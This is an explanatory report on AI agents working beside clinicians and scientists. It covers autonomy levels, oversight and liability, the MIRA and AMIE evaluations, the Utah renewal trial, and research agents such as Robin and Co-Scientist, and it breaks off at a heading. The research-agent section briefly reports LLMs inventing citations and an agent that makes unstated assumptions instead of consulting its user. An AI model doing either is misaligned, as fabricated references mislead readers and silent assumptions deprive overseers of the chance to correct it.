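# General-Purpose AI Agents Beside Human Experts in Healthcare and Science: Oversight, Accountability and Risk

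## What a general-purpose agent is and what it would do beside an expert

An AI agent is a computer system that pursues a goal over several steps, choosing its own actions and using tools such as databases, software or laboratory equipment. A general-purpose agent can be set to many different tasks without being rebuilt for each. Hospitals, companies and research groups have begun to try such agents beside experts. A clinical agent does part of a clinician's work, such as taking a history or preparing an order. A research agent does part of a scientist's work, such as forming hypotheses, running analyses or writing up results. Nearly all of these agents are built around a large language model (LLM), which developers train on large amounts of text so that it can continue a given text. The LLM writes the next step, ordinary software carries it out, and the result goes back to the LLM as more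 text to continue.

The word "agent" has no settled meaning. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, trace the disagreement to the computer science of the 1970s and find that the leading AI companies still define the term differently. OpenAI defines agents by the result, as systems that "independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic defines them by control, counting a system as an agent when an LLM directs its own process and tool use. Lassiter and Bent prefer to treat agency as a matter of degree, based on how far a system acts on its surroundings, learns, works without guidance, pursues objectives and keeps its memory and intent consistent over time. The loose definition matters in practice because a hospital that buys "an agent" might get a program that looks up guidelines or one that places orders, and those need very different oversight. Lassiter and Bent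 also cite a study in which some users misunderstood when they had to take over from the agent.

### One patient with chest pain

A 58-year-old man comes to an emergency department with chest pain. His doctors want to know whether he has acute coronary syndrome, a category that includes heart attacks and other sudden losses of blood flow to the heart muscle. Three generations of software could help them in quite different ways.

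The oldest kind is rule-based decision support, in which experts write down their knowledge as IF-THEN statements. For example, a rule might alert the doctor if the level of troponin (a protein that injured heart muscle releases) exceeds a threshold. Such a rule works the same way every time, and anyone can inspect it. But no alert appears if nobody orders the troponin test, and the software cannot help with a problem for which nobody wrote a rule.

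Next came models that learn one task from examples. *Foundation models for generalist medical artificial intelligence* (Moor, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) describes a typical one, trained on chest X-rays that annotators have marked as positive or negative for pneumonia. The model would classify this man's X-ray the same way, but it could not assess his heart or write the radiology report. By then, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had approved more than 500 AI models for clinical medicine, most of which handled one or two narrow tasks. The number has since grown to more than 1,200 AI-enabled tools with FDA clearance, according to Handler (2026) in *Clinical AI Has Boomed*, a summary of a Stanford and Harvard review of the field.

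An agent would start from the goal. Dinc and Ardic, in *Medical AI Agents for Clinical Decision Support*, use almost this case and divide the agent's work into planning, action, reflection and memory. Told to evaluate the man for acute coronary syndrome, the agent plans which tests he needs, in what order, and what to do after each possible result. It then acts by searching his electronic health record (EHR), the computer system that holds a patient's notes, results and orders. It also retrieves the relevant guideline and calculates his risk. Reflection means checking its own work for missing data or contradictions that a clinician should see. Memory lets it compare a second troponin result with the one from three hours earlier. If the first result is normal but the pain began only an hour ago, a good agent would propose repeating the test because troponin takes time to rise, whereas the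 simple threshold rule would not raise an alert. The same agent could then help adjust another patient's blood thinner, with new instructions but no new training.

All this gives the agent more ways to fail. Dinc and Ardic observe that agents often fail in how they carry out a task, for example by stopping too early, choosing the wrong tool or not reporting an ambiguity, and less often because of a single wrong prediction.

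### From a generalist model to an agent

In April 2023, Moor and colleagues proposed "generalist medical AI" in the journal *Nature*, the best-known version of the idea that one AI system could do many medical tasks. A clinician would give the model a new task by describing it in plain English. The model would accept any mixture of images, text and laboratory results, and would use medical knowledge to explain its answers. Moor and colleagues were forecasting, and they acknowledged that existing models with some medical reasoning ability worked only with text and did not reliably state facts. *Towards Generalist Biomedical AI* (2024) introduced a benchmark of 14 tasks for developing such models, from answering medical questions to reading mammograms.

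Most of the uses that Moor and colleagues imagined produced something for a human to read, such as a draft report or a bedside warning. LLMs moved from answering to acting when developers connected them to tools. By 2025, Handler reports, researchers were having models retrieve information, place orders and complete multistep tasks in simulated health records. Google's AMIE was interviewing actors playing patients, and research systems were running computational studies from first idea to written paper.

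### Why use them

The most common argument for using agents is that there are too few clinicians. WHO's *Health workforce* projects a worldwide shortage of 11 million health workers by 2030, up from the 10 million it projected in 2022. The present workforce is a little over 70 million. An agent that took histories or handled routine requests would save clinicians time, but only if they could check its work faster than they could do it themselves, without reconstructing every case from the beginning.

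Prescription renewals are a favorite example because they are frequent and many patients have trouble getting them. Utah Department of Commerce's *Utah and Doctronic Announce Groundbreaking Partnership for AI Prescription Medication Renewals* (2026) says that renewals make up roughly 80% of all medication activity and that delays cause lapses in treatment. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) lists the shortage of providers and the cost of seeing one among the obstacles. A European survey reported in *The benefits of online access to prescription medicines* gives a rough idea of how many lapses easier renewal might prevent. Of respondents with chronic illnesses, 21% had taken a medicine late at least once in the previous six months. About a third of those, or 7% of all chronically ill respondents, called lack of time to refill a prescription an important reason.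 Lack of time is therefore a real problem, but it accounts for a minority of lapses. The survey also concerned online pharmacies, which save the patient a trip to the counter but do not replace the doctor's authorization. Automated refill programs provide better evidence. Gerke and colleagues, in a 2026 article excerpted in Guts and Growth's *AI Pilot Prescription Renewal in Utah*, accept that these programs have meaningfully increased adherence to drugs for blood pressure, cholesterol and diabetes.

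In science, the argument for agents is about the volume of data. Moor and colleagues mention UniProt, a database that describes the functions of millions of proteins, far more than any laboratory could read through. *Medical AI and AI for Medical Sciences* makes a similar point about medicine, where a single physician cannot easily master a growing body of knowledge. AI seems most dependable with large amounts of data. Handler describes a model that used readings from wearable sensors to predict hospital patients' deterioration 8 to 24 hours before the standard alerts, and others that forecast future diagnoses after training on tens of millions of health records. But the developers of these prediction models fixed the question in advance. A research agent would also choose the question and the method of analysis, and success at prediction is weak evidence that it would choose well.

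### Why hesitate

Some errors cannot be undone, such as a patient taking a wrong dose or a research agent using up the last of a tissue sample, which ends that line of work. Other errors do their harm slowly. In an April 2026 letter about the state's trial of AI prescription renewals, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) warned that patients who keep refilling without an assessment "may remain on outdated or suboptimal therapy for months or years". No one would notice such an error on the day it happens, because the prescription stays the same while the patient's condition changes. Gerke and colleagues note that a physician may catch early toxic effects, a worsening disease or failing organ function, and may use the visit to discuss stopping a drug. The board wanted the state to suspend the program immediately. The American College of Physicians (2026), which has 163,000 members, wrote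 to the board in June to urge strong safeguards and continued physician oversight.

A general-purpose system is also harder to check than a narrow one, as Moor and colleagues anticipated. When a model classifies a tumor from one scan, one radiologist can tell whether it is right. A generalist model might read the scan together with a tissue slide, then produce a classification, a treatment recommendation and a justification with statistics and references. Checking all of that could take a panel of radiologists, pathologists and oncologists. Generalist models are also hard to test in advance, because users can set tasks that nobody thought to test. A flaw in the underlying model also affects every application that developers build on it.

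Test scores are less reassuring than they might seem. Handler describes an experiment in which researchers altered medical exam questions so that the right choice became "none of the other answers". The questions required the same reasoning as before, yet the accuracy of leading models fell, in some cases by more than a third. On tests of reasoning under uncertainty, models performed closer to medical students than to experienced physicians and tended to commit firmly to one answer. Handler acknowledges that newer models have overtaken many of those tested, so these scores are dated. But in a review of more than 500 studies of medical AI, only 5% had used real patient data, a gap that better models do not fill.

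Much of the disagreement is about whether anyone can tell a routine case from an exception before acting on it. Advocates are thinking of the many ordinary prescription renewals and analyses, while the physicians who object are thinking of the patient whose kidneys have begun to fail since the last visit. The damage an unnoticed exception can do depends on what the agent is allowed to do before a human checks.

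### A scale of delegation

Engineers have graded automation for decades. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) follows the practice from a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for the remote control of undersea machines to the levels that now describe self-driving cars. For AI agents, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, name five levels after the role left to the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. For agents beside doctors and scientists, a simpler scale will do:

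1. The agent advises, and a human does the work.
2. The agent drafts, and nothing takes effect until a human approves it.
3. The agent acts, and a human reviews what it did afterwards.
4. The agent acts alone. People may be able to read its logs or switch it off, but nobody has the job of checking its decisions.

Penda Health, a primary care provider in Kenya, worked with OpenAI to install an agent that reviews urgent care visits in the background and advises clinicians, who are free to ignore its advice. Handler reports fewer diagnostic and treatment errors across tens of thousands of patients.

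Utah's renewal trial, run by the company Doctronic, began with drafting for approval. In the opening phase in spring 2026, a licensed practitioner had to authorize every request, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. The plan is to withdraw that requirement in stages. The same software can therefore move up the scale with no change to its code, because its place depends on how people supervise it. Approval can also become less effective while the requirement stays in place. Feng and colleagues list "user disengagement and meaningless approvals" among the unsolved design problems.

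UpDoc, a product for adults with type 2 diabetes, is the closest example in medicine of software that acts first and is reviewed later. The FDA's *510(k) Substantial Equivalence Determination Decision Summary*, the record of its clearance as a device similar to one already on the market, describes how the work is divided. A clinician chooses the insulin, the starting and maximum doses, the rule for adjusting the dose and the blood sugar target. The patient reports readings by voice or text, the software replies with dosing instructions, and the clinician follows progress through a web portal. HLTH's *UpDoc Debuts First FDA-Cleared Patient-Facing Clinical LLM for Insulin Management* (2026) dates the clearance to December 2025.

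The company's chief executive, Sharif Vakili, argues in Healthcare Innovation's *Is Chronic Care Management Ready for Clinical AI Agents?* that without this arrangement patients wait perhaps three months for an appointment at which a doctor can change the dose. He says that in a two-month randomized trial of a research system that preceded UpDoc, 81% of patients brought their blood sugar under control, against about 25% with usual care. The FDA's summary marks clinical studies of UpDoc itself as "not applicable". UpDoc is not a general-purpose agent. An LLM conducts the conversation, but a fixed calculation sets the dose within the clinician's limits, and those limits probably account for much of its safety.

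An example of an agent that acts alone has to come from research. Feng and colleagues put The AI Scientist, a system that carries out machine-learning studies and writes the papers, at their observer level, where the user can read activity logs and press an emergency off switch but cannot otherwise take part. Letting an agent act alone is easier in research than at a bedside, because a poor machine-learning paper hurts nobody on the day the system writes it. The observer level also includes agents whose work someone audits later. Medicine has reason to separate required audits from optional logs, because a doctor who must review an agent's decisions the next morning protects a patient better than a log that no one has to read.

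### Oversight, accountability and liability

Hospitals already delegate work to people they do not fully trust. For example, a doctor in her first year of training might order a potassium infusion under a senior doctor's supervision.

Human oversight is any arrangement in which a person can see, correct, approve or stop what a trainee or an agent does. In live supervision, a senior doctor stands at the bedside, ready to interrupt. The doctor might instead read an order before the pharmacy releases the drug, which is called asynchronous oversight when the order comes from an agent. In retrospective review, the doctor reads a sample of last week's charts, too late to change the care those charts record.

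Accountability is the duty of an identifiable person or body to explain a decision and bear its consequences. If the infusion runs too fast and the patient's heart stops, the senior doctor has to explain to the family, the hospital and perhaps a licensing board how the order got through, and he may lose his license. Liability is the narrower, legal responsibility to compensate for harm, and it may fall on the hospital even though no one in its management saw the order. Oversight, accountability and liability do not always occur together. A supervisor who slept through the night exercised no oversight but still has to account for the shift, and a hospital can pay a family without anyone explaining what happened.

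The comparison between an agent and a trainee holds for oversight but is weaker in other respects. A trainee shares accountability because she too can lose her license. An agent has no license or money, so people and companies have to answer for what it does, and it may be unclear which ones. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) summarizes a journal article in which Jaiswal and colleagues argue that when a physician wrongly renews a prescription, the line of responsibility runs through a named clinician, a license, a board and an insurer. When software renews it, the line runs through the developer, a physician who reviewed an earlier batch of requests, a state agency, the pharmacy and the patient who accepted the terms of service.

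Supervisors also give a trainee more freedom as she improves. They can do this with some confidence because a young doctor who handles one kind of case well will usually recognize when the next kind is beyond her. It is much less safe to assume this of a general-purpose agent, so a hospital would need evidence for each new task before giving it the same freedom.

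## How a clinical agent takes a case from first question to treatment plan

*Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Ferber, Hilgers and colleagues, *Nature*, June 2026) reports a test of MIRA (Medical Intelligence for Reasoning and Action), an agent that handles a whole emergency visit. MIRA interviews the patient, orders and reads tests, makes a diagnosis, prescribes drugs and arranges admission. It writes its orders in a form that hospital software could carry out. It runs on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024. The test used a sandboxed electronic health record (EHR) system, which had no connection to a working hospital. The cases came from MIMIC-IV, a research database of records from a Boston teaching hospital covering 2008 to 2019, and a second LLM played the patients.

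### A pneumonia case, order by order

The supplement to *Towards autonomous medical artificial intelligence agents* (Kather, 2026) illustrates the process with a case of pneumonia. Jakob Kather's group at Dresden University of Technology built MIRA.

At the start, MIRA has only the patient's main complaint. Its instructions begin by calling it "a medical superintelligence" and direct it to ask one or two questions at a time, starting with open ones. The LLM that plays the patient has the history from the real record and a list of the patient's regular medicines. It answers open questions in one to three sentences, avoids medical jargon and denies any symptom not in the history. It must also withhold what the hospital found later. This patient has a cough, shortness of breath and a fever.

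After taking the history, MIRA calls a tool named Plan. The software then sends the conversation so far to the same LLM with different instructions, and the LLM writes a list of next steps with if-else branches, such as using a CT scan if ultrasound is unavailable. MIRA has to follow this plan. It calls Plan again when the test results are in, and once more before it closes the case.

When MIRA requests a physical examination, the software returns what the Boston doctors had already written down, in this case weaker breath sounds on both sides of the chest.

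MIRA selects blood tests from 246 named values. In the example it orders blood counts, kidney and liver values and several others. The white cell count is 13.6, above the normal limit of 10, which fits an infection. Creatinine, a measure of kidney function, is slightly high. Three requested values come back as "N/A" because the Boston doctors never measured them. The imaging order has fields for the type of scan (CT) and the body region (chest), and a note asking the radiologist to rule out pneumonia. MIRA receives the radiologist's written report, not the images, and the report describes a dense consolidation in the upper left lung. For each test the software supplies only the earliest result on file, so that the patient always appears as he did before treatment.

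MIRA diagnoses pneumonia, prescribes two antibiotics along with the patient's regular medicines, and admits him to the hospital. The prescription tool requires each order to specify the drug, dose, unit, frequency and route, such as ceftriaxone, 1 gram, once per 24 hours, intravenous. The planning instructions give "Starting intravenous antibiotics may help address any potential infection" as an example of a bad order. The software stores each order in the format of Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR), a standard for exchanging data between hospital systems, so a pharmacy's computer could read the order without anyone retyping it.

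To select an operation, MIRA searches a catalogue of 85,257 procedures, receives up to ten matches and must choose one by its exact name. TU Dresden's *AI agent MIRA supports clinical workflows in electronic health records* (2026) describes eleven tools and more than 85,000 possible actions, nearly all of which are entries in this catalogue. One of *Nature*'s referees singled out fixed menus as a safety benefit because an LLM restricted to a list cannot order a test that does not exist. It can still order the wrong test, and nothing in a correctly completed form shows that a dose is wrong.

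### How it did against ten doctors

Ferber and colleagues ran MIRA on 574 cases of eight conditions. Almost two-thirds were cases of appendicitis (148), cholecystitis (an inflamed gallbladder, 129) or pulmonary embolism (a blood clot in the lung, 90). Two groups of doctors each worked through the same 311 of these cases, with one doctor per case in each group. The first group had four residents (doctors still in specialty training) and two specialists, and the second had four board-certified physicians with 7 to 11 years of experience. The doctors questioned the same simulated patient as MIRA and could choose from the same tests and drugs, but they used a point-and-click screen.

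MIRA reached the correct diagnosis in 87.8% of cases and the doctors in 78.1%, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher. The release attributes the 78.1% to a panel of six physicians, but the case counts in Kather's supplement suggest that it belongs to the four board-certified physicians. In the comparison with those four, MIRA alone was right in 48 cases and the doctor alone in 18, a net advantage of 30 cases out of 311, or 9.7 percentage points. Against the panel of six, MIRA's net advantage was 50 cases, which puts the panel's accuracy at about 72%.

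| Condition | Shared cases | Only MIRA correct | Only the board-certified doctor correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Urinary tract infection | 45 | 11 | 4 |
| Pancreatitis | 42 | 8 | 1 |
| Pneumonia | 26 | 8 | 3 |
| Appendicitis | 43 | 5 | 0 |
| Diverticulitis | 44 | 6 | 3 |
| Cholecystitis | 45 | 4 | 2 |
| Pulmonary embolism | 45 | 3 | 2 |
| Pancreatic cancer | 21 | 3 | 3 |
| All | 311 | 48 | 18 |

The overall difference is very unlikely to be due to chance, but there are too few cases of any single disease to establish a difference for it. This limits comparisons between diseases, such as one made by Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield, an outside expert in Science Media Centre Spain's *Two AI models demonstrate their potential for patient management* (2026). Xing argued that conditions with clear test results, like appendicitis and pancreatitis, produced most of MIRA's lead, and that the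 gap was smallest for pneumonia and urinary tract infections. The counts do not support the second claim, because in proportion to the number of cases, pneumonia shows the largest gap and urinary tract infection the third largest.

Xing's other, stronger point is that extra information alone could explain MIRA's better diagnoses, since MIRA requested about 51% of the blood values in each record and the board-certified doctors about 28%. In the peer review file of *Towards Autonomous Medical Artificial Intelligence Agents*, Kather told a referee who had raised the same problem that MIRA typically requested seven more blood values per patient than the doctors, which cost little, and still far fewer than the Boston hospital had. The doctors more often asked for the scans that the Boston team had used, but they also asked for more scans that the record did not contain. This is a fair answer to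 the worry about cost, but it does not settle whether MIRA diagnosed better because of its reasoning or because it had more information.

An average of 81% of MIRA's drug decisions per patient followed current guidelines, against 46% for the board-certified doctors. Most of the gap came from painkillers, which accounted for 99 of the 157 guideline decisions in MIRA's net lead. In appendicitis, the doctors prescribed a suitable painkiller in only 24% of cases. MIRA and the doctors were often close on the more consequential drugs. The doctors did slightly better on antibiotics for cholecystitis and MIRA did slightly better on blood thinners for pulmonary embolism, but neither difference was statistically significant. Urinary tract infection was an exception, with suitable antibiotics in 78% of MIRA's cases and 22% of the doctors'. The score does not distinguish between a doctor who chose a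 poor drug and one who entered none because the patient was not real.

A board-certified physician also audited 468 of MIRA's drug orders, covering 56 patients. He found 11 wrong dose values and 15 wrong routes of administration, but no severe drug interactions, allergy conflicts or doses unsuited to failing kidneys. In one case MIRA correctly started two overlapping blood thinners for a pulmonary embolism but did not write down that the injected one should stop after five to seven days. A ward doctor would normally catch this the next morning, but if nobody did, the patient would stay on both drugs and could bleed.

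Every patient in the main study had needed admission, so the researchers wrote 80 more cases to test whether MIRA could also send people home. It admitted all 38 patients who needed a bed and 9 of the 42 who did not. An emergency department would rather admit someone unnecessarily than send home a patient who needs a bed, but unnecessary admissions would strain a hospital that is already full.

### What the referees objected to, and what changed

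The first draft, written when MIRA was still called AIDOC, drew much harsher criticism than the published paper deserves. One referee cited "severe flaws". Kather replied over three rounds, and some of the objections no longer apply.

The draft compared MIRA only with the first group of six doctors, made up of four residents and two specialists. The referees thought this group could not represent "human physicians" in general. Kather replied that residents provide most of the daily care in German emergency departments, but he also recruited the four board-certified physicians, who did better than the first group but worse than MIRA. Adding them fixes most of the problem. Four people are still a small sample of a profession, however many cases each sees, and none of the ten doctors is certified in emergency medicine because Germany has no such certificate.

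The second complaint was that the LLM judges were built on GPT-4o, the same model that runs MIRA, and might favor answers phrased like their own. They scored the diagnoses, the procedures and the adherence to guidelines, while ordinary software with no LLM matched the laboratory and imaging orders. Because of the possible bias, a board-certified physician checked the judges' work. The physician and the LLM agreed on diagnoses 96.5% of the time, and their disagreements favored neither MIRA nor the doctors, which largely settles the objection.

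The draft reported that MIRA correctly listed 94.6% of the drugs patients were already taking, while the doctors listed 5.1%. But many doctors had written "continue home meds", a common shorthand in a busy emergency department, and the scoring gave them no credit for it. The published version counts such phrases as a full match, but this hardly narrows the gap. MIRA now scores 95.2% and the board-certified doctors 12.5%, because most doctors had not written even the shorthand.

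The published supplement treats this as a measure of how complete the documentation is, and Kather no longer presents it as a comparison of medical skill. The supplement cites studies in which a full medication history took a median of 24 minutes and emergency physicians spent about two minutes an hour on the task. Doctors leave the job to a colleague on the ward or a pharmacist, so it is a sensible first job for an agent, with a doctor approving the list. It provides very little evidence about whether an agent or a doctor would treat the patient better.

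Two referees objected that the study had removed patients whose diagnosis was unclear, and the question has not been settled. Kather denied it, saying that reviewers had excluded only 26 of 600 candidate cases, all because the database lacked a crucial piece of evidence, such as a pneumonia patient's chest X-ray taken at another hospital. This is a reasonable ground for exclusion, but it concerns only the last step of the selection. Before that, the researchers had chosen patients whose diagnosis in the emergency department matched the one at discharge. This removed people who came in with one suspected disease and turned out to have another, the patients for whom an emergency doctor's judgment matters most.

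In a further check, a physician reviewed about 30% of the shared cases with all the early test results in hand and agreed with the recorded diagnosis in all 90. Kather rightly offers this as proof that the answer key is sound. It also suggests that the cases were not very ambiguous once someone had the right information. The doctors in the experiment therefore probably lost most of their points while gathering information, which is where the interface and the simulated patient have the most influence.

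Kather declined some requests. One referee wanted several thousand more cases, since the LLM judges could mark them without taking up doctors' time, but Kather answered that 574 already exceeded the number in comparable studies. The same referee then asked for a warning that GPT-4o might have seen MIMIC-IV during training, which would make the accuracy figures an upper limit. The published paper includes this warning, though Kather thinks such overlap is unlikely because researchers must register to get the data. The referees had no further requests in the final round.

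### AMIE, an agent built around the consultation

Google's AMIE (Articulate Medical Intelligence Explorer) talks with the patient and keeps an internal list of possible diagnoses, which it updates at each turn. For example, if a woman with chest pain mentions a long flight, pulmonary embolism should move up the list, and a good next question would be whether one of her calves is swollen. For treatment, AMIE retrieves clinical guidelines and lists of approved drugs, and uses Google's Gemini model to bring its plan into line with them. It writes the plan as text rather than filling in order forms, so somebody else has to turn the plan into orders. That person has a chance to notice a mistake that a completed MIRA order would carry straight into the record system.

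Researchers have tested AMIE mainly with simulated clinical examinations (OSCEs), in which actors play patients and examiners score the consultation. In an early study of 159 cases, AMIE outperformed physicians. The disease management study, which appeared in *Nature* in the same week as the MIRA study, was more ambitious because it followed patients over several visits. Treatment often depends on how the patient responded to the last treatment. For example, a doctor who has prescribed a blood pressure drug needs to know at the second visit whether it worked and whether the patient is still taking it.

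In that study, Liévin, Palepu, Weng and colleagues compared AMIE with 21 primary care physicians on 100 such scenarios in five specialties. Nature Asia reports that AMIE matched the physicians in its overall reasoning about management. Its treatments and investigations were more precise, and its plans followed guidelines more closely. It also outperformed physicians on the harder questions in RxQA, a new test of reasoning about medication.

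Xing called the study methodologically careful, with randomization and blinded assessment. But AMIE's advantage on guidelines is less impressive than it sounds, because the researchers designed the scenarios to reflect two British sources of guidance, and AMIE has a retrieval system for looking up guidance. Alfonso Valencia of the Barcelona National Supercomputing Centre told Science Media Centre Spain that following guidelines so closely may or may not help in practice, where doctors often need to adapt to the individual. A guideline for diabetes and a guideline for kidney disease can give conflicting advice about the same patient.

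Xing also pointed out that on one benchmark in the paper, general-purpose models with no special clinical training scored about as well as AMIE. He took this to mean that AMIE's advantage may come more from general progress in AI models than from the system Google built around them. If he is right, the results should improve as the models do, and hospitals will be able to get similar performance from products not designed for medicine. Outsiders cannot easily check this because Google has not released AMIE, though the code for MIRA is open.

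The patients in these AMIE trials communicated by typing. A video call demands more of an agent, since a doctor on camera can notice that a patient is struggling for breath, or ask him to press on his abdomen and say where it hurts. In a May 2026 study of 120 simulated audio-visual encounters, doctors equalled or beat a system called the AI co-clinician. A video study from August 2026 reported expert-level results. The field moves quickly and the later system may be better, but two studies with different designs are too few to establish a trend. The May result is a reason not to assume that an agent that does well in a typed chat will do equally well when it has to watch and listen.

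### Why simulated results may not carry over to the clinic

Simulated patients give clearer and more consistent histories than real patients often do. The LLM that talked to MIRA drew on a history that a doctor had written up afterwards, with the confusion removed, and one referee called it a "perfect historian". Kather responded with an extensive audit. The simulated patient never revealed the diagnosis in 933 conversations, nor in 880 attempts to trick it into doing so. When the researchers rephrased a question, its answer stayed consistent 99.4% of the time. That consistency is itself unrealistic, because real patients often change their accounts. MIRA was able to list all 26 of one patient's regular medicines, for example, because the simulated patient could recite them.

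The researchers also tested MIRA with more difficult patients. In 80 cases they had the patient insist that he was healthy, fear cancer because a friend had it, show great anxiety, speak only French, speak only German or state a different sex from the one in the record. Kather told the referees that this did not degrade MIRA's performance, but according to the supplement, accuracy was 94% with the ordinary patients and fell by between 1 and 10 percentage points in all six variations. None of the falls was statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons. However, a test with 80 cases could easily miss a real decline of several points, and the fall in every variation is a reason to run a larger one.

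AMIE's researchers used human actors, who bring back tone and hesitation but have limits of their own, as Kather pointed out when a referee recommended them. The actors in the early AMIE study included medical students, residents and nurse practitioners, who know how to describe a symptom, and their scripts contained the diagnosis. Examiners designed the OSCE to give every candidate as similar a patient as possible, which is fair to the candidates but removes much of the variety that makes a clinic difficult.

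The record in a simulation is also tidier than a hospital's. When MIRA asked for a test that the Boston doctors had not done, it got no result. Kather defends this as safer than having an LLM invent one, and he is probably right. But it means a mistaken line of investigation yields nothing, whereas in a hospital it can turn up a harmless cyst that misleads everyone. Results also arrived within seconds, and no patient got worse while waiting for a scan.

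Each case also had a single correct answer, and the main score depended on naming one of eight conditions. The cases were more complex than textbook vignettes, since many patients had other illnesses and one was taking 34 medicines. But emergency doctors sometimes see people with two acute problems at once, and people with nothing that a test can detect.

Neither MIRA nor AMIE, in a typed conversation, physically examines the patient. When a patient has abdominal pain, a doctor often forms an opinion during the examination, by feeling whether the muscles tighten and watching the patient's face. MIRA received the opinion of a doctor who had already done this. In a real emergency department, an agent would depend on a nurse or doctor to examine the patient and write down the findings, and the quality of those notes would limit the quality of the agent's work.

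The comparison was probably also unfair to the doctors. One referee objected that the researchers had "optimized" the task for an AI agent. Kather answered that the doctors had the same options as MIRA and no limit on the length of the conversation, while MIRA had to finish within 20 turns. However, hospital systems usually let a doctor order a standard panel of blood tests with one click. In the study, the doctors had to tick individual values on a list of about 250, which is tedious for a person but not for an LLM. This may explain some of the gap in blood tests, and perhaps in diagnoses. A referee suggested asking the doctors how realistic they found the system. Kather declined because their memories would have faded by then, but plans such a survey for future studies.

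A newer LLM in place of GPT-4o would very likely score higher on the same 311 cases, but the result would have the same weaknesses. For AMIE, some evidence already exists from a trial with real patients, in which doctors wrote more practical and more cost-effective plans than the agent did. For MIRA, a referee proposed a cheaper intermediate step, a "Wizard of Oz" experiment. A clinician would secretly act as the record system, delaying some results, refusing some scans for lack of capacity and supplying plausible findings for tests that the original doctors never ordered. Kather called the idea excellent but left it for a later study.

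## How a research agent gets from a question to a claimed finding

Researchers could check MIRA's answers against the diagnoses that the Boston doctors had already recorded. But a research agent works on a question that nobody has answered, so people have to work out afterwards whether its finding is true.

Three systems with published results divide the work differently. Google's Co-Scientist proposes hypotheses for scientists to test (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist*, 2026). Robin, built by the research organization FutureHouse, also analyzes the results and uses them to choose the next experiment (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, *Robin*, 2025). Kosmos comes from Edison Scientific, a company with some of the same researchers. It starts from a dataset scientists have already collected and produces written reports (Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues,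 *Kosmos*, 2025).

| Step | Co-Scientist | Robin | Kosmos |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the question | People | People name a disease | People supply a goal and a dataset |
| Reading and proposing hypotheses | Agent, with people steering | Agent | Agent |
| Choosing what to test | People, from a ranked list | People, from a ranked list | Agent |
| Laboratory work | People | People | None during the run |
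| Analyzing the data | People | Agent, with instructions from experts | Agent |
| Writing up | Agent writes proposals | Agent draws the main figures | Agent writes reports |

Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) reviewed the field in *Position* and found that most research agents leave people to set the goal and judge the finished work. The agents seldom ask for more help. When the researchers gave an agent built on GPT-5-mini, a small LLM, a way to consult its user and encouraged it to do so, it asked one question across ten research tasks. When it lacked something it needed, it tended to make an assumption and continue.

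### Reading the literature

FutureHouse tried Robin on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. Robin used the disease's name to generate general questions about its biology, and a literature agent called Crow answered them from 151 papers. Robin then listed ten possible causes, each with a laboratory test for drugs that might counteract it. The cause it ranked first concerned the retinal pigment epithelium, a layer of cells that swallows and digests waste from the light-sensing cells. Robin proposed looking for drugs that would make these cells swallow more, and searched about 400 papers to find 30 candidates among existing compounds.

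One of the candidates, Y-27632, worked in the first round of experiments. When Ghareeb and colleagues looked into why Robin had suggested it, they found a single paper reporting that the compound helped sluggish human retinal cells take up more waste. Scientists had already proposed drugs of this class for the other, "wet" form of the disease. Robin's contribution was to connect the two, and some people online called the idea obvious in retrospect. In The Scientist's *An AI-Powered Scientist Proposes a Treatment for Blindness*, Andrew White, one of the project's leaders, took that as a compliment because it meant people found the idea believable. It is reasonable to want a system that can read 400 papers to find connections that any specialist would accept but none has published.

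An agent is also limited by what it reads. Co-Scientist relies on open-access papers, so it can miss important work behind a paywall. It also sees few negative results, because scientists often do not publish them, so a drug that failed in one laboratory can look untried. If a published finding is wrong, the agent may build on it. LLMs also invent references. Emami and colleagues cite a check of papers accepted at NeurIPS 2025, a leading AI conference, that found 100 invented citations in 51 papers. Gottweis and colleagues found that when the agent that criticizes Co-Scientist's hypotheses could search the web, the system produced fewer implausible ideas that merely looked new.

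### Ranking the hypotheses

An agent can propose far more hypotheses than a laboratory can test. Co-Scientist and Robin rank hypotheses through a tournament in which an LLM compares two at a time and picks a winner. In Co-Scientist, one agent writes hypotheses, partly by staging a debate. Other agents criticize them, run the matches and rewrite the most promising ones, which then compete again. Co-Scientist rates the hypotheses with the Elo system used for chess players, in which beating a strong opponent earns more points than beating a weak one.

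Robin's 30 drug candidates allow 435 possible pairings, of which it judges 300 at random. It then fits a Bradley-Terry-Luce model, which gives each hypothesis a strength *s* such that

P(*i* beats *j*) = *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ).

A drug with three times the strength score of another should win 75% of their head-to-head comparisons. Robin estimates the scores that best fit the results and ranks the drugs by them.

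These strengths measure the judge's preferences, which may have little to do with what works. FutureHouse therefore based the judge's instructions on choices that experts had made between pairs of hypotheses. On average, 7.25 of the judge's top ten hypotheses were also in the experts' top ten. When the same pair came up again, the judge chose the same winner 88% of the time and the experts only 61%. The ranking is stable because the judge is consistent, but the experts changed their choices often enough to suggest that they had no firm standard for the judge to learn.

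Across 203 research goals, Co-Scientist's ratings kept rising the longer it ran, but they came from its own judge. The check by human experts covered only 11 problems. The experts who had set the problems ranked the outputs of four AI systems from best (1) to worst (4). Co-Scientist came first with an average rank of 2.36, a narrow lead given that four equally good systems would each average 2.5. Gottweis and colleagues say the evaluation is too small for reliable conclusions.

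Choosing the question may be harder still. *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question* (2026) describes a coding agent that chose its own questions and wrote five papers without research input from people. AI reviewers rated the papers at or just below the standard for a workshop, below the standard for a main conference, and low on novelty and generality. People still had some influence, because the one or two sentences that set the agent's field changed the kind of research it did.

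### Testing them in the laboratory

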